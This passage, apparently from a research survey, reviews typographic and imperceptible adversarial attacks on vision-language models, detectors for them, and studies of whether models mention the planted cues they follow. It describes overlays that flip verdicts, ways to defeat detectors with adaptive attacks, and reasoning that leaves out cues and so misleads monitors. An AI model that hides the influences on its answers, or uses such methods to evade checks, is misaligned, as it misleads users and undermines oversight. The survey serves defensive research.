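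The simplest attacks are much less effective against newer models. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached, and finds that VLMs with larger language models were less vulnerable. In *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 99.1% of the questions about these photographs, but only 54.8% of the questions about images with the kind of attack Qraitem and colleagues devised. The second set of questions is harder even without an attack, but Lu and colleagues raised the score to 76.7% by neutralising the text, so the text accounts for many of the errors.

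### Claims of authenticity on AI-generated images

It is much harder to tell from a picture whether it is AI-generated than whether it shows an apple or an iPod, so a caption that answers the question may have more influence. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested this on seven VLMs: three specialised detectors, two open general-purpose models, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added one small line of text or a logo at the top of each image and tried to change verdicts both from "real" to "AI-generated" and from "AI-generated" to "real".

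The table gives flip rates on one of the two datasets, which has 1,250 real and 1,250 AI-generated images. A flip rate is the share of images that the model judged correctly without the overlay and wrongly with it.

| Overlay | GPT-5.4, real to "fake" | GPT-5.4, fake to "real" | Claude Sonnet 5, real to "fake" | Claude Sonnet 5, fake to "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 7% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
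| "REAL" or "FAKE" | 33% | 45% | 61% | 37% |
| "Answer: REAL" or "Answer: FAKE" | 33% | 58% | 35% | 40% |
| File path containing "real" or "fake" | 80% | 17% | 97% | 14% |
| Getty Images or Gemini logo | 41% | 46% | 31% | 32% |

The random words changed few verdicts, so the meaning of the text matters much more than how it obscures the picture. The models also detected AI-generated images poorly without any overlay. GPT-5.4 recognised 49% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 42%.

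Overlaid text also misled the specialised detectors. When the overlay was "Answer: REAL", Veritas++ changed its verdict on 79% of the AI-generated images it had caught. That overlay is partly an instruction, so it resembles the injected instructions that a later section covers.

The file path influenced the model much more when it implied AI generation than when it claimed authenticity. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the model accepted the first kind of path as evidence but dismissed the second as misleading. A model can therefore, at least sometimes, read a planted claim and reject it.

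Lee and colleagues tested whether the models were following the text regardless of its truth by adding the correct label to 100 images that each of two specialised detectors had misjudged. The label corrected 64% of the errors for Ivy-xDetector and 61% for Veritas++, while random words corrected fewer, at 38% and 15%. The random-word figure is high for Ivy-xDetector because almost any text pushes it towards "real", which corrects its mistakes on real photographs. As with the circled exam answer, the models were right for a bad reason, and a test of accuracy alone would have counted the overlay as an improvement.

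Models that could answer either directly or after written reasoning were usually more vulnerable with reasoning, which gave the higher flip rate in 42 of 48 comparisons. For Qwen3.8, the overlay "FAKE" flipped 42% of correct verdicts on real photographs without reasoning and 87% with it. In some outputs, the model cited the planted text as part of its evidence. Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable. The same overlay flipped 57% of these correct verdicts for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and 89% for one with 27 billion.

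This seems to contradict Westerhoff and colleagues, who found that larger language models helped. Different tasks may explain this. A better model can recognize an apple and disregard a note that mislabels it, but when the picture doesn't settle the question, a model that reads text better may just give the caption more weight. Neither study tested this explanation.

The text doesn't have to be conspicuous. *Nearly Solved?* (Levy and Liebmann, 2024) tested a file path written in white letters at 7% opacity in the bottom-right corner of frames from deepfake videos. The path suggested that the frame came from a dataset's authentic images. Levy and Liebmann asked GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, whether each frame was real or fake and why. The overlay flipped 6.64% of the model's correct "fake" verdicts, or about 20 frames. With so few frames and no random-text control, some of the flips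 may be chance variation between runs.

In some of the cases where GPT-4o's verdict flipped, its explanation cited a lack of evidence of manipulation and did not mention the overlaid text. A user who read the explanation to check the verdict would have found no reason to doubt it. Levy and Liebmann don't report how often this happened. The next section covers other researchers' measurements of how often models mention a cue they follow.

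### Asking the model to ignore the text

In 2024, Qraitem and colleagues tried to counter this by telling four models not to trust writing in the image. The instruction helped GPT-4V most and LLaVA 1.5 a little, but it made the other two worse. None of the four became as accurate as it had been on clean images.

It worked better to ask the model for a description first. Cheng and colleagues told LLaVA 1.5 to describe the visual details of the image in two rounds before answering, and the gap between its accuracy on clean and attacked images shrank from 42.3 to 18.2 points. When they asked it to focus on colours and shapes without writing a description, the gap shrank only to 31.6 points. The description presumably helped because it added facts about the object to the text the model used to answer. That depends on the model describing the object, and in Lee and colleagues' tests the written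 reasoning sometimes repeated the false claim instead.

A newer prompt asks the model to inspect suspicious text or logos before answering. Lu and colleagues tested it on four VLMs, and it corrected only 19 to 29% of the errors the attacks had caused, so models evidently can still use suspicious text after being told to look for it. The prompt also made wrong 2 to 13% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. GPT-4.1-mini's overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 71.9%.

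An instruction may help more if it reaches the image encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. Telling it to ignore text made it more robust to a sticker naming the wrong object, but someone still has to decide when to give that instruction.

### Honest text

That decision is difficult because most writing in images is accurate, and often it is what the user is asking about. A model should believe the words on a price tag, a medicine label or a street sign. Even the overlays on the AI-generated images look like legitimate evidence, since a Gemini logo on a picture is normally a good reason to think that Gemini made it. A detector that flagged every image containing text would flag nearly every document and street scene.

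*Read or Ignore?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem. In some versions of the same scene, the model must read the text to answer correctly, and in others it must ignore the text. Recent models and existing defences fail to do both well. A model that ignores all writing would be useless for reading a menu, but it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks.

A better warning sign is an answer that depends on the text when it shouldn't. *QuISE* offers a consistency test for this, which runs on every image with no prior check for tampering.

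1. The VLM lists the text it can read in the image, a separate text-recognition tool locates it, and the VLM selects the pieces that might influence its answer.
2. The software makes two copies of the image. In each, it replaces the selected text with words unrelated to either the question or the picture, using different words in each copy.
3. The VLM answers the question again for both copies. If the two answers are valid and agree, that answer replaces the original one. Otherwise the original stands.

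Suppose the note reading "pear" on the apple is changed to "theory" in one copy of the image and "moment" in the other. The model should answer "apple" both times, and the software then replaces the original answer, "pear", with "apple". If the user had instead asked for the name on a shop sign, the model would answer "Theory" for one copy and "Moment" for the other. Because these answers differ, the software would keep the name that the model originally read.

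Restoring accuracy on these images requires changing what the text says. In a preliminary experiment, two vision-language models averaged 57% accuracy on 600 attacked images. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise restyling the text raised this to only 65%, because the models could still read it. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% on clean images.

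Lu and colleagues tested *QuISE* on 8,558 attacked images with four VLMs. *QuISE* restored the right answer to 67.9 to 75.0% of the questions that a model had answered correctly on the clean image but wrongly on the attacked one (the recovery rate). Of the answers that were correct despite the attack, it made 0.5 to 1.1% wrong (the harm rate).

The harm rate, like the other rate, covers only attacked images, so it doesn't show how often the test makes correct answers wrong on ordinary images. That depends on the question. Across 9,006 answers about clean pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects, *QuISE* turned no correct answer into a wrong one. But on questions that required reading genuine text, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its original score, and only 40% when the test used a single edited copy and no agreement check. Under the rule in step 3, the two-copy test can lower the score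 only when both edited copies lead to the same new answer, which can happen when the model guesses from the rest of the scene.

Lu and colleagues built *QuISE* to correct answers and did not test it as a way to warn users about tampering. Software could easily show a warning whenever the answers for the two copies match each other but differ from the original answer. The results on honest text suggest that many of these warnings would be false when the question is about something written in the image. The test images also came from existing attack datasets, so none were adaptive attacks.

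### Text that the model does not report

*QuISE* can replace only text that the VLM lists, and a VLM may not list all the text a person can read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space. Thin, sharp outlines form the letters of one phrase, such as "SORRY ROBOT", and soft shading forms the letters of the other, such as "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people read both phrases completely in 96% of the images.

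Six commercial models, from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, transcribed the outlined phrase correctly in 80 to 99% of the images. None transcribed the shaded phrase in any image. İncidelen and colleagues then told the models that there were two phrases and explained step by step how to separate them. The best result for the shaded phrase was 1%. The two Gemini models now usually returned a second phrase, but it was almost always wrong and often unrelated to the real one. Asking a model whether it has missed some text can therefore lead it to confidently make up text that isn't in the image.

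When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels wide, the outlines disappeared and the result reversed. The models read the shaded phrase in 94 to 100% of the images, and neither they nor the human participants could read the outlined one. The models can evidently read soft shading, but not while sharper text covers it. İncidelen and colleagues tested only transcription, so it is unknown whether a phrase the model doesn't report can still influence its answer to another question. If it can, a check that relies on the model's own transcription would miss that phrase. Running the check at several resolutions might catch some of these phrases.

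## Whether models mention a planted cue they follow

GPT-4o may have followed the overlaid file path when it called a deepfake real, though its explanation didn't mention the path. Researchers measure how often models follow cues without mentioning them by planting a cue that points to a wrong answer, checking whether the model switches to that answer, and searching its written reasoning for any mention of the cue.

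### Cues in the question and cues in the image

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked vision-language models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Each object had a coloured box around it. They tested three cues in the question: a hint naming an option, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. They also tested three roughly matching cues in the image: a written hint, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects. Each question had one version with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. They then used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' reasoning as stating reliance on the cue, mentioning the cue without relying on it, or not mentioning it.

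Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, mentioned relying on a cue much more often than other models, which almost never mentioned it. But even the reasoning models reported image cues less often than text cues, and subtle cues less often than explicit ones. They hardly ever mentioned cues based on the thickness of a box or on left-right arrangement.

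Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. As evidence, they report that models often cited the background when classifying birds as land or water birds (41 to 94% of the time, depending on the model), but almost never cited gender when judging hair colour. But the models' accuracy also depended much less on gender than on background, so they had less reliance on gender to mention.

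Balasubramanian and colleagues also found reasoning that supports the right answer and then abruptly switches to the wrong one. For example, a model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue was misleading, so a reader who knows nothing about the cue could treat them as a warning sign. However, the reversals were less common with image cues, and the researchers have not tested them as a practical detector.

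### More mentions and more errors

A model that mentions a cue may be rejecting it or following it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, therefore recorded both whether each response mentioned the cue and whether it followed it. In one task, the model sees a scene of coloured polygons and answers a question such as what colour the eight-sided one is. The question, the options and the right answer stay the same across four conditions: no cue, marks on the image that endorse a wrong option, text in the prompt that endorses it, or both. The polygon remains clearly visible in every condition.

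A targeted error means the model picks the wrong option endorsed by the cue, and a silent failure means it does so without mentioning any cue. A mention counts even if the model rejects the cue, but merely repeating the suggested answer doesn't. The researchers kept only scenes where the model had answered correctly without a cue, to avoid blaming the cue for questions the model couldn't answer anyway.

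The main comparison uses 50 such scenes and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

| Outcome | Marks on the image only | Marks and misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and mentions one (acknowledged error) | 4 | 43 |
| Follows the cue and mentions none (silent failure) | 40 | 6 |
| Resists the cue and mentions one | 3 | 0 |
| Resists the cue and mentions none | 3 | 1 |

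Adding the text cut silent failures from 40 to 6, but targeted errors rose from 44 to 49. The arithmetic is simple:

silent-failure rate = targeted-error rate × share of targeted errors that mention no cue

The rate of silent failures fell from 80% to 12% because the model mentioned more of the cues it followed, not because it followed fewer. A developer who tracked only this rate might wrongly conclude that the model had become more robust. All 43 responses that mentioned a cue gave the wrong answer, and the only response that resisted a cue did not mention it. Mentioning a cue therefore does not show that the model resisted it. Chat assistants have likewise disclosed hidden text in a PDF and still acted on it.

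Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with an explanation that named only the text cue. Three named only the marks, five named both, and six named neither. The explanations therefore mentioned the marks in 8 of the 49 errors, compared with 4 of 44 when the marks were the only cue, so the drop in explanations that mentioned no cue came almost entirely from mentions of the text. Someone reading these explanations would usually learn about a suggestion in the prompt, which they may have typed themselves, but not that somebody had marked the image.

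The marks alone moved 44 of 50 answers to the option they indicated. But Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not ask the model whether it could see the marks, so it is unclear whether the model failed to identify them or identified them but didn't mention them.

### Other models and tasks

Rahimiakbar and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more open models and a second task, which used everyday photographs with recoloured objects.

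| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors, marks only | Targeted errors, marks and text | Silent failures, marks only | Silent failures, marks and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 49 | 40 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 | 57 | 19 | 49 or 50 |
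| Photographs, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Photographs, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 | 24 | 7 | 23 |

On polygons, three of the four models made more errors but fewer silent ones. On photographs, errors and silent failures both rose for every model, even though three of the four mentioned cues more often overall. Qwen3.5-9B is perhaps the clearest example of why mentioning a cue and following it are separate measures. With both cues on the polygon scenes, it mentioned a cue in all 48 responses, but followed it in 24 and resisted it in 24.

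Results also varied by task in smaller tests of commercial models with both cues present. On two-option questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned a cue. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the endorsed wrong answer in 19 of 21 cases, but mentioned a cue in 15 of those 19. On the recoloured photographs, Claude followed the cue in 2 of 49 cases and mentioned one in 38 of the other 47, which is what a user would want. GPT-6 Luna did not follow the cue in any of 48 cases, but mentioned one in only 4.

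Across the open models, in 11 of 12 conditions, models resisted a cue less often when their response mentioned it than when it didn't. This pattern is fragile, because removing a single model reverses it in six of the 12. Similarly, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models given only text tended to be less accurate where they mentioned hints more often.

The groups of scenes are small, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose their main comparison after the fact. After they correct for all 24 comparisons, the rise from 44 to 49 errors could be chance. But the argument depends only on there being a case in which silence fell sharply and errors did not, and the fall in silence is far too large to be chance.

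The experiment also can't show that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it, because adding text simultaneously strengthens the suggestion, repeats it, and supplies something easy to mention. The open models have 4 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models or models with reasoning turned on may behave differently. The labels are less of a concern, because the AI judge that decided whether each explanation mentioned a cue agreed with the final human labels in 112 of 113 checks.

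### Asking for evidence or for a report

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried prompting models to disclose more by asking for the visual evidence and any cues. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, the prompt increased errors in seven, left them unchanged in two and reduced them in three. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures fell from 6 to 0, but it still made 39 targeted errors. On 65 photographs, its error rate rose from 83% to 95%, and it mentioned cues less often than it did without the prompt.

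Warning the model about the cue had a similar effect. When the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong, silent failures fell from 39 to 5 on 49 polygon scenes, while targeted errors stayed at 43.

Asking models to disclose cues can also produce false reports. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put misleading hints into text-only multiple-choice questions for 11 language models. When told to check for hints and report them, the models reported a hint in 68% of questions that contained none. In a separate comparison, the share of answers that followed a hint rose from 30% to 53% when models were given the same instruction. Mehta did not use the same questions in each condition, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the rise, but the result does not suggest that the instruction protects models from following hints.

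Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. They had mentioned the hint in only 21% of their original responses, but when asked, they said they had noticed it in 99% of cases. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left it out. This conclusion is too strong, because the follow-up question suggests there was a hint, and the model could reread the original question before replying. A "yes" shows that the model can find the hint when asked, which is useful to a suspicious user, but doesn't show that it had identified the hint while answering.

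### Removing an object instead of adding a cue

A planted cue tests only whether the explanation mentions that cue. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) instead removed something that was already in the picture. In one example, the model had to judge whether a photograph supported the statement that children were running near ducks, and an AI image editor removed the ducks.

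The model answers and explains itself separately for the original image and the edited one. Menzat and colleagues measure how far its answer probabilities moved:

shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of option k before and after the edit. If three options go from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, the shift is 0.70. They then calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether either explanation mentions the object. If explanations mentioned objects regardless of their influence on the answer, the correlation would be zero.

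The study tested eight open models on about 5,300 pairs of images from two datasets. When the model answered first and then explained, the correlation averaged 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. When it reasoned first, the averages were 0.20 and 0.13. For every model, explanations written after the answer tracked the influential objects better, even though they couldn't have affected the answer. Reasoning written first was less informative, although it looks more like a record of how the model reached its answer.

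When removing the object changed the chosen answer, explanations written afterwards mentioned the object in 45 to 59% of cases, and reasoning written beforehand did so in 34 to 54%. These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are. In a control with one model, Menzat and colleagues had the editor redraw 500 images without removing anything. This changed 3.6% of direct answers and 8.0% of answers given after reasoning, compared with 9.4% and 13.8% when the editor removed an object. Many of the changed answers may therefore have had nothing to do with the object, in which case a correct explanation would not need to mention it. Answers also seem to be less stable when the model reasons first, which could explain some of the lower correlation for reasoning written beforehand.

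This method measures whether an explanation includes the evidence behind an answer. It doesn't test whether the model detects the edit, since the model is never given the two images together. But it does show that explanations can be incomplete even without a planted cue, which matters because an attacker can delete evidence as well as add it.

### What an explanation can tell someone watching for tampering

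A model's mention of a planted cue is most useful as something the user can check. If the explanation of the apple photograph refers to a note reading "pear", the user can look for the note, cover it, and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is harder to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such an explanation may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. They tested this by having text-only models generate many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a tag in the text or a black square next to an option, generating more explanations barely raised that chance. Those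 hints are more like marks on an image than a professor's opinion is, so asking a model again may not get it to mention a visual cue.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a text hint had influenced an open reasoning model. In 55% of them, the hint appeared in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer, and in another 12% it appeared in neither. Software that checks the reasoning could catch many cases that a user who reads only the answer would miss.

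Even a detailed explanation may not reveal what produced the answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied how five multimodal reasoning models responded when a user asserted a wrong answer. On mathematical questions with figures, they replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had written before the user's assertion. This restored the correct answer in 79% of the cases where the model had followed the user. They conclude that the user's assertion changes the model's reasoning, which then causes the wrong answer.

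An experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues suggests another possible explanation. They inserted different text at the start of Qwen2.5-VL's replies to 50 misleading photographs. The model answered 30 correctly when the inserted text was its own reasoning from the version without cues. It answered 38 correctly when the text was only its earlier answer, and 1 when the text was the reasoning with the answer removed. On these simple colour questions, restored reasoning may therefore help mainly because it names an answer. The reasoning steps could matter more in mathematics, where the model has to work the answer out.

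*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model, acting as a monitor, could detect the influence of a misleading hint by reading a VLM's reasoning. The VLMs received maths problems as images, with the hint as the only relevant typed text. When told that there might be a hint, the monitor was fairly good at detecting its influence on models trained to reason at length, because they often mentioned it. When asked only whether the answer came mainly from the text or the image, the monitor did worse on those models, because their long, fluent reasoning seemed to be based on the diagram. The second question worked better for models without that training, because their shorter reasoning more obviously contradicted the image.

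The results were similar for most hints when the researchers put the hint in the image. A person checking for tampering usually doesn't know what kind of cue to look for, so the monitor that received no warning is the more realistic test.

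## Detecting imperceptible perturbations from the model's own processing

Unlike a sticky note or a thick box in a photograph, an adversarial perturbation is usually invisible to users, and a model's explanation is unlikely to mention it. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of attack in the numbers a model computes while it processes an image.

### The perturbation budget

The budget ε of a perturbation is usually the most that any single colour value may change. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while models work with values from 0 to 1, so researchers write budgets as fractions such as 8/255. At that budget, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. But the attacker chooses each change separately, and an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels has three million colour values, three for each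 pixel.

Changes this small can have large effects on VLMs. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperceptible perturbations can control each token of a model's output, which lets an attacker bypass safety training or extract private information, among other things. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open VLMs through their image encoders alone. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the attack changed the meaning of each model's one-sentence description for at least 93% of 1,000 photographs.

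Making a model describe a particular unrelated picture was much harder. At the same budget, the attack worked on 2% of images for Phi-3.5-Vision and 41% for Granite-Vision, which in one example described a military tank as an ambulance. The 93% may be slightly too high, because another language model judged whether two descriptions differed in meaning, and Zini and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size.

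### Uncertainty as an alarm

The idea that uncertainty could expose an attack comes from work on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that a perturbation moves an image away from the kinds of images the network learned from, so its predictions there should be unstable. To measure instability they used dropout, which switches off random units in a network. Developers normally use it only during training, but Feinman and colleagues left it on and ran each image through the network 50 times. Their uncertainty score is

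U = (1/T) Σ ‖yₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ yₜ‖²

where T is the number of runs and yₜ is the list of label probabilities from run t. Suppose there are two labels and two runs, which give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The first term is 0.66, the second is 0.58, and U is 0.08. If both runs gave the same probabilities, U would be zero.

They combined this with a density score, which measures how close the image's internal representation is to those of training images with the same label. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on house numbers and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Some of the clean images contained random noise of about the same size as the attacks, so the detector was not just picking up noise.

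The same paper also showed a serious weakness in using uncertainty alone to detect attacks. When an attack stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty was higher than on the original image for 83% of CIFAR-10 photographs. When the same attack continued well past that point, uncertainty was higher for only 4%, presumably because the attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the predictions became stable again. A detector based only on uncertainty would have rated nearly all of these attacked images as safer than the originals. The combined detector still had an AUROC of 0.95 against this attack because it also used the density score.

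### Adaptive attacks

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including both of these scores, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They considered attackers who don't know a detector exists, those who know what kind it is, and those who know all its parameters.

Some detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. One, which uses the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. Another relied on the border pixels of the digit images, which are almost always exactly zero until an attack changes them. The density score also did poorly on photographs. Feinman and colleagues had found that one version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner lowered the score for 92% of CIFAR-10 images, but Carlini and Wagner used another version and found that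 the score rose for 80%.

Dropout uncertainty held up best. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it, and still caught 60% in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then looked for a perturbation that would produce the same wrong label in many copies of the network, each with different units switched off. When all the copies agree, the measured uncertainty is close to zero. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but they were still imperceptible.

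The detector would have seemed fairly robust if testing had stopped after the first adaptive attack. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust unless the testers tried hard to break it, and a detector's inventors have little incentive to do so.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose that a detector is robust up to a distance ε for some photograph. This means that it labels the original correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

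1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for one the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.

If the attacker changed the photograph by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 must succeed, because the original is within the search radius of ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it is also correct.

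A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. The results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough.

This doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. The search in step 2 is far too slow to run in practice, so a working detector wouldn't immediately provide a working classifier. The argument also concerns the worst perturbation within the budget, and a detector can fail on that one and still catch an attacker who doesn't know about it. It assumes a fixed list of labels, so it applies most directly to a VLM when the question has fixed options. Still, the argument is a good reason to be suspicious of a very high detection rate against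 perturbations until somebody has attacked the detector itself.

### An irrelevant question about a clock

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, built one of the first detectors for perturbations in VLMs. They worked mainly with InstructBLIP, an open model that condenses each image into 32 tokens before passing it to the language model. The method has four steps:

1. Take 5,000 photographs and make an attacked copy of each, with a budget of 8/255.
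2. Give the model each of the 10,000 images with the question "Is there a clock?" In each of the language model's 32 layers, record how much attention it pays to each image token as it produces the first word of its reply, using only the highest value among the attention heads. This gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per image.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate clean from attacked images using these numbers.
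4. When a user submits a new image, run the clock question on it as well and apply the classifier to the attention values.

The researchers asked whether there is a clock because yes/no questions produced more regular attention patterns across clean images than other questions did, which makes departures easier to spot. The answer itself doesn't matter. The difference between clean and attacked images is simple enough that a two-level decision tree using a couple of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of attacked images, though it also wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones.

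The table shows results for the full classifier, with false-alarm rates calculated from the paper's precision figures. Except where noted, the photographs come from COCO, the collection used for training.

| Test | Attacked images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of attack as in training, 8/255 | 96.5% | 1% |
| Different attack algorithm | 97.8% | 1% |
| Larger budget, 16/255 | 98.5% | 1% |
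| Smaller budget, 4/255 | 82.8% | 1% |
| Smaller budget, 2/255 | 38.2% | 1% |
| Photographs from another collection, ImageNet | 93.8% | 10% |

PIP detects perturbations from an unfamiliar attack algorithm well, but it is much worse at detecting weak perturbations. The paper doesn't report how often the weaker attacks changed the model's answer, so some of the images PIP missed may have been harmless.

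False alarms seem to depend mostly on where the photographs come from. The paper reports a 10% false alarm rate on COCO when the attack targets the image encoder, and attributes this to the change of attack. That explanation can't be right, because false alarms happen on clean images, which are the same whatever the attack. Every other COCO test of this classifier gave about 1%, and the figures for this test are identical to those for ImageNet, so they may be a copying error.

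PIP detects tampering with a separate classifier, trained on thousands of labelled examples, that reads the model's attention values as it answers yes or no about the clock. The model itself gives no warning, and it may still give the user the wrong answer the attacker wanted. PIP is therefore good evidence that these attacks leave a trace inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model uses the trace or could describe it. Each new model needs its own classifier, and someone who has access only to a commercial chatbot can't read its attention values.

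Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about PIP. Their closest test used 200 images from Attack-Bard, an attack that was created without access to InstructBLIP and fooled GPT-4V about 45% of the time. On four versions of InstructBLIP, PIP caught 98 to 100% of these images and wrongly flagged 4 to 11% of clean ones. This is encouraging for attacks designed without PIP in mind. But an attacker with the model's weights could try to change the answer while keeping the attention values normal, and the experience with dropout is a reason not to assume this would fail.

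### Redrawing the picture from its caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, use the model's output instead of its internals. If an attack has made a VLM describe a tank as an ambulance, a picture drawn from that description should look nothing like the original:

1. The VLM describes the image.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates a new picture from the description.
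3. An image encoder such as CLIP computes an embedding for each picture, z for the original and z′ for the new one.
4. The software calculates their cosine similarity, (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖), and flags the original if the result is below a threshold.

With one CLIP encoder and the captioning model UniDiffuser, similarity averaged 0.72 for clean images and 0.41 for attacked ones. The ranges overlapped, with clean images scoring as low as 0.24 and attacked ones as high as 0.87. The best threshold caught 92% of attacked images and flagged 8.5% of clean ones.

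A second version randomly picks the text-to-image model and the encoders for each image, and adds a little random noise to the encoders' weights, so that an attacker can't know exactly what to optimise against. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, this version was right 93 to 99% of the time for three captioning models. It did worse on models answering questions, scoring 90 to 92% for Img2Prompt, 85% for LLaVA, 81% for OpenFlamingo and 67% for MiniGPT-4, where three competing detectors reached 85%. One likely reason for the lower scores is that a short answer such as "three" gives the text-to-image model very little to draw, though the attacks also differed.

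MirrorCheck mostly tests whether the VLM's description of an image is reliable, and only indirectly whether somebody altered the image. It could flag an untouched photograph that the VLM has misdescribed. It would probably miss a perturbation that leaves the description correct, including one that changes only the model's confidence (see the next section).

Fares and colleagues tested adaptive attackers. They argue that such an attacker has conflicting goals, because the description must be wrong but the picture generated from it must still resemble the original. But the detector compares embeddings, and a perturbation can change the original's embedding too. One of their results shows this without any adaptive attack. When the detector used the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 on one set of attacks against UniDiffuser, attacked images scored 0.81 on average and clean ones 0.75. The detector was right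 only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The attack had probably been optimised against that encoder.

In the main adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole system but not the random choices it would make. Accuracy ranged from 71% with one encoder and the most noise to 99% with ten encoders. The test used only ten pairs of images and targets. An appendix reports a second adaptive attack and varies how many of the detector's encoders the attacker knows:

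| Encoders in the detector | Attacker knows all, no noise | Attacker knows all, with noise | Attacker knows all but one, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

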